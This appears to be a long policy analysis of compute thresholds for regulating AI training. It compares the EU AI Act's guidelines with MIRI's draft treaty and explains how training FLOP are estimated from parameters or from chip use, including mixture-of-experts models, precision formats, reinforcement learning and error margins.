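| Above 10²⁷, total by year's end | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

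The median forecast is that developers will release about 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, about 23 in 2027 and about 34 in 2028. Only the 2026 figure is within the advised target of 10 to 20. Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ would therefore solve the workload problem for a year or two before the regulator had to raise it again.

The bottom row barely changes, so a relative threshold may appeal to a regulator with a fixed budget. But that stability comes partly from Kumar and Manning's assumption that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models much as they did before. If developers instead trained many models of nearly equal size, the number within a factor of ten of the largest would rise.

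The forecast has done reasonably well so far. Epoch AI's mid-2025 count of 33 to 55 models at or above 10²⁵ is consistent with the range for the end of that year. Kumar and Manning's ranges also covered the real numbers for 2020 to 2023, but this is limited evidence because they had fitted the model to data from those years. Their data leave out obscure models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for the lower thresholds, but they also count models from every country, including some that nobody will offer in the EU. A separate projection for 10²⁵ by Erben and colleagues ranged from 25 to about 2,000 models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, which is too wide for planning a budget.

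### MIRI's three thresholds

MIRI's draft treaty separates research-scale from production-scale training most clearly, and its thresholds are far lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the full text with a commentary.

| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
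| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The middle tier is much stricter than an ordinary licence. Before the run, the developer must report all its training code and data and the estimated FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be on site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The developer can use only methods on an approved list.

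The separate limit on post-training is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't realistically stop people from using the released models, but it might stop large modifications to them. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, even if it continues the original pre-training.

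The technical body grants exceptions for safety evaluations and similar uses, and can also grant them for other work that its director considers safe. An exception can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the inspectors will approve a smaller run. The United States and China can each veto these exceptions.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research itself, whatever its scale. Their treaty covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over many sites to avoid monitoring, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each line of work as either banned or controlled, and controlled work would continue under monitoring. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling,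 would remain unrestricted.

Under these restrictions, a student in the lowest tier could train a small model by a known method without telling anyone, but might break the treaty by using the same few chips to test a more efficient way of training general-purpose models. In the middle tier, the list of approved methods rules out most experiments with new ones. The laws in the previous section are more lenient towards research than towards finished products. MIRI's treaty is nearly the reverse, since it allows small products made by familiar methods but restricts research into better ones.

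### Why MIRI set them so low

MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. In late 2025, it believed that the largest models were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned it, but might be close to abilities such as automating AI research. It therefore set its thresholds below the existing frontier, and describes this as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to build dangerous AI with the methods available when the treaty starts. MIRI expected the treaty to start in one or two years, so part of the margin is meant to absorb improvements made before then.

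The lower threshold is set at 10²² FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The treaty's limit on unmonitored chips is designed to match this threshold, since the largest cluster it allows would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. Monitoring the middle tier would also show whether models of a given size were becoming more capable despite the research ban, and the technical body could then adjust the thresholds.

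Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for governments reluctant to accept a limit below what companies already do. The treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. It shows that such limits are possible, but a navy could count its rivals' battleships and knew roughly what each could do. A government that gives up training above 10²⁴ FLOP would not know how much benefit it was giving up or how much risk it was avoiding.

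Another LessWrong reader pointed out that the ban starts at a tenth of the level where the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold, so politicians may dismiss it as extreme. The reader also suspected that the legal thresholds reflected what was politically possible more than any analysis of safety. That may be true, but it doesn't support 10²⁴ specifically. People who find a 10% risk of extinction plausible, as Scher and colleagues do, will accept large losses for a margin of safety, while those who think the risk is remote will see a ban on useful models that have done no serious harm. The choice between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ depends much more on that disagreement than on what is known about training.

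The other treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also tend to pair a threshold for oversight with a higher one for prohibition. A drafter can therefore borrow this structure without using MIRI's numbers, which MIRI calls a best guess. Governments could also adopt the structure in stages. In MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, the United States and China first track AI chips at home and agree to share some information. They later tell each other about major training runs, and only then negotiate limits that each can verify.

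### Open research models under these thresholds

Research groups outside the big companies have trained several large models and documented them openly, so we can check where they would fall relative to the thresholds. Erben and colleagues recommend estimating training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The table applies this estimate to rounded figures that the developers have published. BigScience, an international collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, develops the OLMo models. Two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

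| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Under MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (2024) | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 4 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

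The treaty would subject all of these runs to oversight. A French laboratory that wanted to repeat BLOOM would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector in its computing centre. OLMo 2 32B exceeds the ban's threshold by only about 20 per cent, so whether it was banned could depend on how the treaty's officials counted its operations. By contrast, all five runs are below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, although they are at or above the 10²³ that the EU treats as a sign of a general-purpose model.

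These are the largest projects of well-funded groups, and most academic work is much smaller. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²² FLOP only after 1.7 trillion tokens, so the free tier allows many student projects and small-scale comparisons of known methods. But a university could not train a competitive general-purpose model from scratch in that tier, and it could do only limited further training on an existing one. Apertus 70B would reach the post-training limit after about 240 billion more tokens, less than 2 per cent of the data its developers originally trained it on.

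A ban meant to leave public research alone would work better at 10²⁵ than at 10²⁴, because only the higher threshold would allow all five models. MIRI could reply that a university's model is as dangerous as a company's model with the same abilities. That is reasonable, but it means the treaty protects only small-scale research.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends on how fast training methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the compute needed for a given ability after *t* years is:

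compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *r*ᵗ

MIRI and many others use an efficiency gain of threefold a year, a figure from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. The study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year over the whole period. Another researcher, Whitfill, has argued that correcting for a bias in the data could cut the total by about a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly rate to about twofold.

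*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and got a higher estimate. It combined many models' scores on many tests into a single scale of ability, then looked at how much compute developers needed to reach a given point on it. It found that the compute needed to match Meta's first LLaMA model fell about fivefold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to tenfold. MIRI also said in 2025 that recent data seemed to show a trend much faster than threefold a year.

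Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that no single rate of algorithmic progress applies to training runs of every size. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

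The biggest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, the design behind most current language models. This gain grew with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. For small runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year.

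The table shows how these rates would change the compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. The last row is a stress test with a rate well above the estimates here.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed in two years | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (upper limit for small runs) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 11 years |
| 2-fold (2024 study, corrected) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
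| 3-fold (usual figure) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold (2025 estimate) | 4 × 10²³ | 2.9 years |
| 16-fold (stress test) | 4 × 10²² | 1.7 years |

The hundredfold column applies to MIRI's treaty because the treaty's upper and lower thresholds are a hundred times apart. If methods improved threefold a year and research were not limited, an ability that today needs a forbidden run of just over 10²⁴ FLOP could be reached with an unmonitored run in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues restrict research mainly for this reason. They also worry about sudden jumps, since the 2024 study credited the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

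Gundlach's results are mildly encouraging for anyone setting a low threshold. If the largest gains appear only in large runs, the ability of models trained with 10²² FLOP should improve more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Capping the size of runs would also hold back some of the gains that depend on size, even without a research ban. However, the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the results for larger runs are extrapolations, so basing a treaty on the slowest rate in the table would be a considerable risk.

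### Lowering the threshold or raising it

Suppose a regulator wants to track every new model as capable as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold should fall to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by late 2026. Another regulator wants to track every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. If it takes Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its threshold should be 5 × 10²⁵, which is already more than a hundred times the first regulator's. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year and efficiency keeps improving threefold, the ratio between the two thresholds will grow fifteenfold each year.

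The case for lowering the threshold is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when better models appear. A system that could help someone build a weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2028, when many more people can afford to train one like it. But a lower threshold also covers older models trained by worse methods. BLOOM used about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would fall almost exactly on the GPT-4 regulator's threshold despite being far less capable than GPT-4. Erben and colleagues suggest that a falling threshold might need a condition on the date of development, which would complicate the rule.

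The case for raising the threshold rests partly on workload and partly on how society adapts. Erben and colleagues point out that people may learn to defend themselves against an ability that was once alarming, sometimes with the help of other AI models. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and deal with capable small models by other means, such as individual designation. This approach works less well for a model that a small group trains and never announces, because the regulator may not hear about it.

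A rule with several tiers can move its thresholds in different directions. Notifying the regulator takes little effort, so the threshold for notice could fall as methods improve, to keep covering models at a fixed level of ability. Testing takes scarce experts, so the threshold for testing could rise as the largest runs grow. The tier between them would grow wider every year, and the regulator would know of many models it had never examined. That is still better than not knowing about them, as long as the regulator can require a model to be tested when something looks wrong.

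The threshold for a ban is harder to adjust. If it stays fixed, it gradually lets through more capable models. If it falls, some projects that were lawful when people planned them become illegal. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately when delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. A drafter who copies this should add a rule for runs already in progress, because thirty days is shorter than most large training runs.

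### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Hooker's broader criticism was that the link between compute and ability is weak and becoming less predictable, and that small models often beat larger ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have strengthened her case since 2024. Some of their ability comes from the computation they do when answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. Developers also use more compute in the later stages of training. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's training compute for post-training.

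The scale of ability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives some idea of how large the mismatch can be. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50 per cent. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-4.5 has 2.09. o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, reaches 2.29, and GPT-5 reaches 2.65, although its final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. If so, a compute threshold set between those two runs would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

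Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't describe everything a model does. Many of the tests involve mathematics and coding, where reasoning models do especially well. Large differences in compute predict ability much better than small ones do. Nobody has trained anything close to GPT-5 with 10²² FLOP, for example. The mismatch is therefore a serious problem for a rule that must rank the leading models precisely, but a smaller one for a rule that separates university experiments from the largest commercial runs.

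The usual reply to Hooker is Heim and Koessler's point that a threshold is only a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, proposed testing every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities and restricting only those that failed. It argued that without a threshold, a government would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which start-ups could not afford and which would mostly find nothing. The obvious alternatives, such as the number of users, are even less related to ability, and many are known only after release. To catch models that reach the same abilities with less compute, the article suggested also covering any model that performs about as well as those above the threshold.

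This is a good defence of the EU's approach. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. It is a much weaker defence of a ban. Under MIRI's treaty, a developer planning a run above 10²⁴ FLOP can't rebut the presumption of danger with test results, because there is no model to test. Unless the technical body grants an exception, compute alone decides whether the run is allowed, so Hooker's criticism applies in full.

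## Counting the operations in one training run

Developers can estimate a run's total FLOP from the size of the model and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Erben and colleagues explain both methods, and the European Commission (2025) includes both in the annex to its guidelines. For an ordinary run, the two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to distinguish a run of 10²² FLOP from one of 10²⁴, but it may not be accurate enough to determine whether a run close to a threshold is above or below it.

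### Counting from the model

The parameter-based method needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number derived from the text and adds the result to a running total. This forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to reduce the prediction error. This backward pass involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each layer's inputs, so that the correction can pass to the previous layer, and the other finds how the error depends on each parameter. Together they add about 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6.

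Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, keeping those parameters fixed while they train the rest. A frozen parameter doesn't need the last calculation, so it takes only 4 operations per token. If a developer trained 10 billion parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model and froze the others, each token would take about 300 billion operations instead of 420 billion.

The token count has to include repeats. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so the token count is 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would understate the number of operations by a factor of 164.

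The formula also works for each later stage of training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 9,000 steps, each with 16,000 examples of 1,000 tokens. That is about 1 per cent of the model's pre-training compute, but more than three times MIRI's proposed limit for post-training. The number of examples per step is a guess, so the total could easily be a few times too high or too low.

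The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the passage. This computation grows as passages get longer. Llama 3.1 405B was trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 per cent of its training on passages of 131,000. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this model, about 6 per cent below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ given by a detailed calculation.

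The Commission offers the formula for some "large" models, which it defines as those with significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. This looks like a drafting error, because with an input of 131,000 tokens a model would need only about 11,000 parameters to qualify, and every modern language model has far more. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites instead compares the input length with the width of the model's layers, which is typically in the thousands. A developer that trains mainly on very long inputs should do the detailed calculation even though the definition as written doesn't require it.

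### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the same rounded size as Apertus 70B. The first method gives:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Now suppose the training takes 92 days on 2,000 H100 chips. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and the chips average 40 per cent of that. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the second method gives:

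2,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (92 × 86,400) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The share of peak, or utilisation, is usually the least certain of the four. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. At 30 per cent utilisation the same cluster would have done 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 50 per cent 7.9 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the typical range for language models, which would put this run between 3.1 × 10²⁴ and 9.4 × 10²⁴. A developer therefore needs to measure utilisation on its own cluster.

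The developer also needs to measure its chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. Common monitoring software instead reports the share of time that a chip was busy, which can be close to 100 per cent even when the chip is working well below its peak. If the developer put 100 per cent into the formula, it would get 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly conclude that it had crossed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nvidia's headline peak speed for the H100 can also mislead. It is about twice the figure used here because it assumes a technique that skips half the parameters in a fixed pattern.

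When a training run is near a threshold, the assumed utilisation alone can determine whether the estimate reaches it. The Commission gives the example of an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, it estimates about 10²³ FLOP, which is its indicative threshold for general-purpose models. The unrounded figure is 1.08 × 10²³. At 45 per cent utilisation, the total would be 9.7 × 10²², just below the threshold.

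### When the two estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both. They would require developers to report both estimates, and would compare the geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold.

However, the annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. The choice hardly matters when the estimates are close, but if one is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other is 1.8 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 9 × 10²⁴, which fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. A rule that averages estimates therefore has to specify which mean to use. It should also require the developer to explain a threefold disagreement, since the most likely cause is a mistake in one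 of the estimates.

The two methods can also agree when both are wrong. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the cluster processes each second and the number of operations the model needs for each token. They derive the operations per token from the parameter count, so a hardware-based estimate that uses this utilisation figure largely repeats the parameter-based one, and an error in the parameter count will appear in both.

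The parameter-based method can assign operations to particular stages and techniques, whereas chip records can't easily separate two programs that share a chip. The hardware-based method, however, works for any style of training and reveals less about the model's design, so Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation if they have to choose one. The Commission lets developers use any method that is accurate enough.

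### Models that use only some of their parameters

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The rest are not used for that token, so the parameter count in the formula should include only the active parameters.

According to its developer, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

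| Parameters counted | Estimated FLOP | Against the EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Active only, 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| All, 671 billion | 6 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The lower figure is right if the reported chip hours are correct. DeepSeek reports about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Even running at full 8-bit speed the whole time, those chips could have done only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than the higher figure.

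The EU's definition of parameters became less clear between the draft and the final text. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* defined the formula's parameters as those active in each forward pass. The final version refers to the total number of parameters but limits the formula to dense models. For other designs, developers have to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which again depends on the active parameters. A reader who applies the formula but misses the word "dense" could overstate DeepSeek-V3's training compute by a factor of 18.

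Counting active parameters correctly measures the work done, but a mixture-of-experts model can do well for its compute because it uses only some of its parameters on each token. DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on many tests, with less than a tenth of the estimated training compute. Someone who thinks V3 deserved the same scrutiny as Llama has a reason to lower the threshold or designate V3 individually. Counting operations that never took place would be a poor substitute, because the total would depend on how many idle parameters a developer chose to include.

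### Sixteen, eight and four bits

Storing numbers in fewer bits makes them less precise but lets chips process them faster. An Nvidia H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Newer Nvidia chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, and the company's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in that format.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the parameter-based estimate stays the same when a developer changes number format. The hardware-based estimate does too, if the developer uses the peak speed for the new format. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the 2,000 H100s in the worked run would finish the same 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 46 days instead of 92. A developer that mistakenly used the 16-bit peak speed for the 46-day run would report half that number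 of operations.

Most runs mix number formats, using higher precision for calculations that are sensitive to rounding error. The developer should then use each format's peak speed for the part of the run done in that format. If the records don't show how the work was divided, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming it was all done in the format with the fewest bits, which may overstate the total but won't undercount operations.

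One argument for counting operations equally at every precision is that a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If this holds for shorter formats, counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one would let a developer train nearly the same model with half the official compute. There is less evidence for 4-bit training, which is newer. If precision does matter there, equal counting will somewhat overstate the abilities of 4-bit models.

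A rule could instead multiply each operation by its length in bits. US export controls on chips use a similar measure, called total processing performance. The H100 gets almost the same rating at 8 bits as at 16 bits, so an official could calculate a run's maximum size without knowing which format the developer used. This approach suits chip rules, which aim to compare what different hardware could do, but it suits a training threshold less well because developers would have an incentive to switch formats just to reduce their official total.

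Some experimental designs reduce each of the model's parameters to about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for these designs. But they get this figure by comparing the operations' energy use, not by counting operations. Dropping the multiplications would at most halve the count.

The AI Act counts floating-point operations, while California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations". A developer that trained mainly with integers could argue that much of its arithmetic falls outside the EU's definition. California's broader wording avoids this argument without burdening anyone else.

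### Reinforcement learning and the cost of attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task. A program or another model grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter, but a developer may generate far more tokens than it trains on.

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of attempts and trains on the best tenth:

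- Generating the attempts takes 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Training on the selected ones takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹¹ = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The usual formula would count only the second figure, for the training step, which is less than a quarter of the total. The training step alone would be within MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, but the full process would exceed it. MIRI therefore needs to specify whether attempts count toward the limit.

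AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searching through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, compared with 10¹¹ for training on the move afterwards, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. They would include the search because the games depended on the model's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

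Some post-training takes less compute. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 405B on a Llama model, and one stage of its post-training used pairs of good and bad answers to teach the model to prefer the good ones. Each token took 6 operations per parameter for training and 2 more for a forward pass through an earlier copy of the model. For 150 million tokens, the total was about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original Llama model.

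The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. When a developer generates private training data, it must also count the samples it throws away. If it generates 100 and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission doesn't mention reinforcement learning attempts by name, but the same reasoning applies to the failed ones, since the developer had to generate them to find the good ones.

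This broad rule applies only to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. It is unclear whether this includes generating attempts during reinforcement learning. The ambiguity will seldom affect large developers, whose pre-training already exceeds 10²³ FLOP, but it could affect small developers that use a lot of reinforcement learning.

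Chip records should account for the compute used on attempts in either case, as long as the developer doesn't reuse its utilisation figure from pre-training. Models write answers one token at a time, so chips often run far below their peak speed. If utilisation fell from 40 to 10 per cent during this stage and the developer still used 40, it would overstate the stage's operation count fourfold.

### Repeated and interrupted work

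The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the work from 6 operations per parameter to 8.

The Commission lets developers leave these repeated calculations out. This is sensible because the calculations save memory but don't teach the model anything, and a developer with more memory could train an identical model without them. But a run that counts as 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could involve nearly 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations on the chips. An official comparing the reported figure with the chips' own counters would need to account for this difference before suspecting the developer of under-reporting.

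Large runs also stop unexpectedly. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues expect a failure about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one, losing any work done since. The estimated effect on Llama 3's utilisation was about 1 per cent, so few rules need to specify whether lost work counts.

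Long stoppages complicate the hardware-based method. Suppose the cluster in the worked run stood idle for 10 of its 92 days. If the 40 per cent utilisation is an average over working days only, the developer should multiply by 82 days, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it is an average over the whole period, it already accounts for the idle days and 92 is correct. When the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission has developers calculate each period separately and add the results.

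A pause in training doesn't reset the count, because the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run and including later development by the same provider. If the developer trained its 70-billion-parameter model on another 9 trillion tokens a year later, it would add 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be about 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold even though neither period of training exceeds it alone.

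### What the EU accepts, and what developers must record

The table summarises how the Commission's guidelines treat the kinds of computation in a single run for the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes in pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |
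| Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | No |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | No |

Developers must estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run. If they expect to cross the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise they must keep monitoring the total during training and afterwards. In a notification, developers give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe how they reached it.

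The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30 per cent. The AI Office's draft presumed an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5 per cent. A developer of a model like Llama 3.1 405B could not have relied on that presumption when using the simple formula, because leaving out attention changes the total by about 6 per cent. The final margin is more realistic for an estimate made in advance. In the worked run, it is just wide enough for a developer that expects 40 per cent utilisation and gets between 30 and 50 per cent.

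Erben and colleagues also proposed letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total. This would reduce paperwork, but a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then be recorded as 8.4 × 10²⁴. A safer version would still require developers to make a rough estimate for the minor techniques and add it to the total. The Commission didn't include such an exemption.

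The European Commission will base its enforcement on these non-binding guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines require developers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. The AI Act separately requires a general-purpose model's technical documentation to cover the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption.

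Someone who wants to be able to repeat the calculation will need more than this. Erben and colleagues recommend keeping these records:

- the number and type of chips used in each stage of training;
- the length of each stage and the utilisation measured during it;
- the number of parameters, including how many are active for each token;
- the number of tokens processed in each stage, and the length of the passages;
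- the number formats used, with the matching peak speeds.

They think cluster-wide averages should be enough, since logs from 100,000 individual chips would be unwieldy and full of minor failures. For reinforcement learning, a drafter should include both the number of tokens generated and the number trained on. Generating tokens may use most of the compute, and nobody can reconstruct that amount without knowing how many were generated.

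### Compute spent when people use the model

Training thresholds don't count inference, the computation a model does when it answers users. The AI Act covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, and the AI Office's draft expressly left out techniques that improve it only while it is in use. The computation used to generate an answer can therefore count if the developer trains a model on that answer, but not if the answer only goes to a customer.

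This is reasonable because nobody knows before release how many people will use a model. Erben and colleagues add that the companies applying these techniques are often not the ones that trained the model.

Adding up all inference would also measure popularity more than ability, so a dangerous model with few users would stay below a threshold that a harmless but popular one would cross. Inference takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 in training, so it overtakes training once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 45 trillion tokens.

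The amount of computation used for each answer affects a model's ability, whether the model reasons at length or produces many answers and chooses the best one. Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they would take the model's training compute from ten times the EU threshold to a tenth of it. None of the rules Ansari surveys attaches a duty to inference.

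Including the compute for a single answer in the total wouldn't solve the problem, because extra computation could greatly improve the answer while barely changing the total. If the 70-billion-parameter model made 1,000 attempts at one question and wrote 10,000 tokens each time, it would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is ten thousand times the compute needed for one 1,000-token answer, but less than a millionth of the model's training compute.

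A regulator can better account for the computation a model uses to answer questions by testing the model with as much computation per question as a determined user could afford. This helps only if the regulator has a reason to test the model, and the training total may not provide one.

### When the error range includes the threshold

Under the Commission's margin, the true total for a reported estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP could be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The guidelines don't explicitly settle such cases, but they suggest that a developer may have to notify the Commission when it can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely".

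The simplest rule compares the best estimate with the threshold and ignores the range. If the rule also lets developers choose their method, a developer near the threshold can calculate the total both ways and report the lower result. With an average gap of 1.4 between the methods, that would often be enough to avoid the duty. A rule should therefore fix the method in advance, or require both estimates and specify how to combine them.

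The upper end of the range is the better test for a duty to notify. A developer with an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a 30 per cent margin would have to file, since the total could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. If the run turns out smaller, the developer has lost little. It can also avoid the duty by measuring more carefully, so the test encourages accuracy from the party best able to provide it. More burdensome duties, such as outside testing, could wait until the run is finished and the developer can replace its forecast with measured figures.

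A ban needs different tests before and after training. Before a run, an inspector could refuse permission if the upper end of the estimated range is above the limit. With a 30 per cent margin and MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10²³. OLMo 2 32B, with an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁴, would need either a smaller design or an exception. After a run, a regulator should have to show that even the lower end of the range was above the limit before punishing a developer. Otherwise it could fine someone for an error that its own guidance allows.

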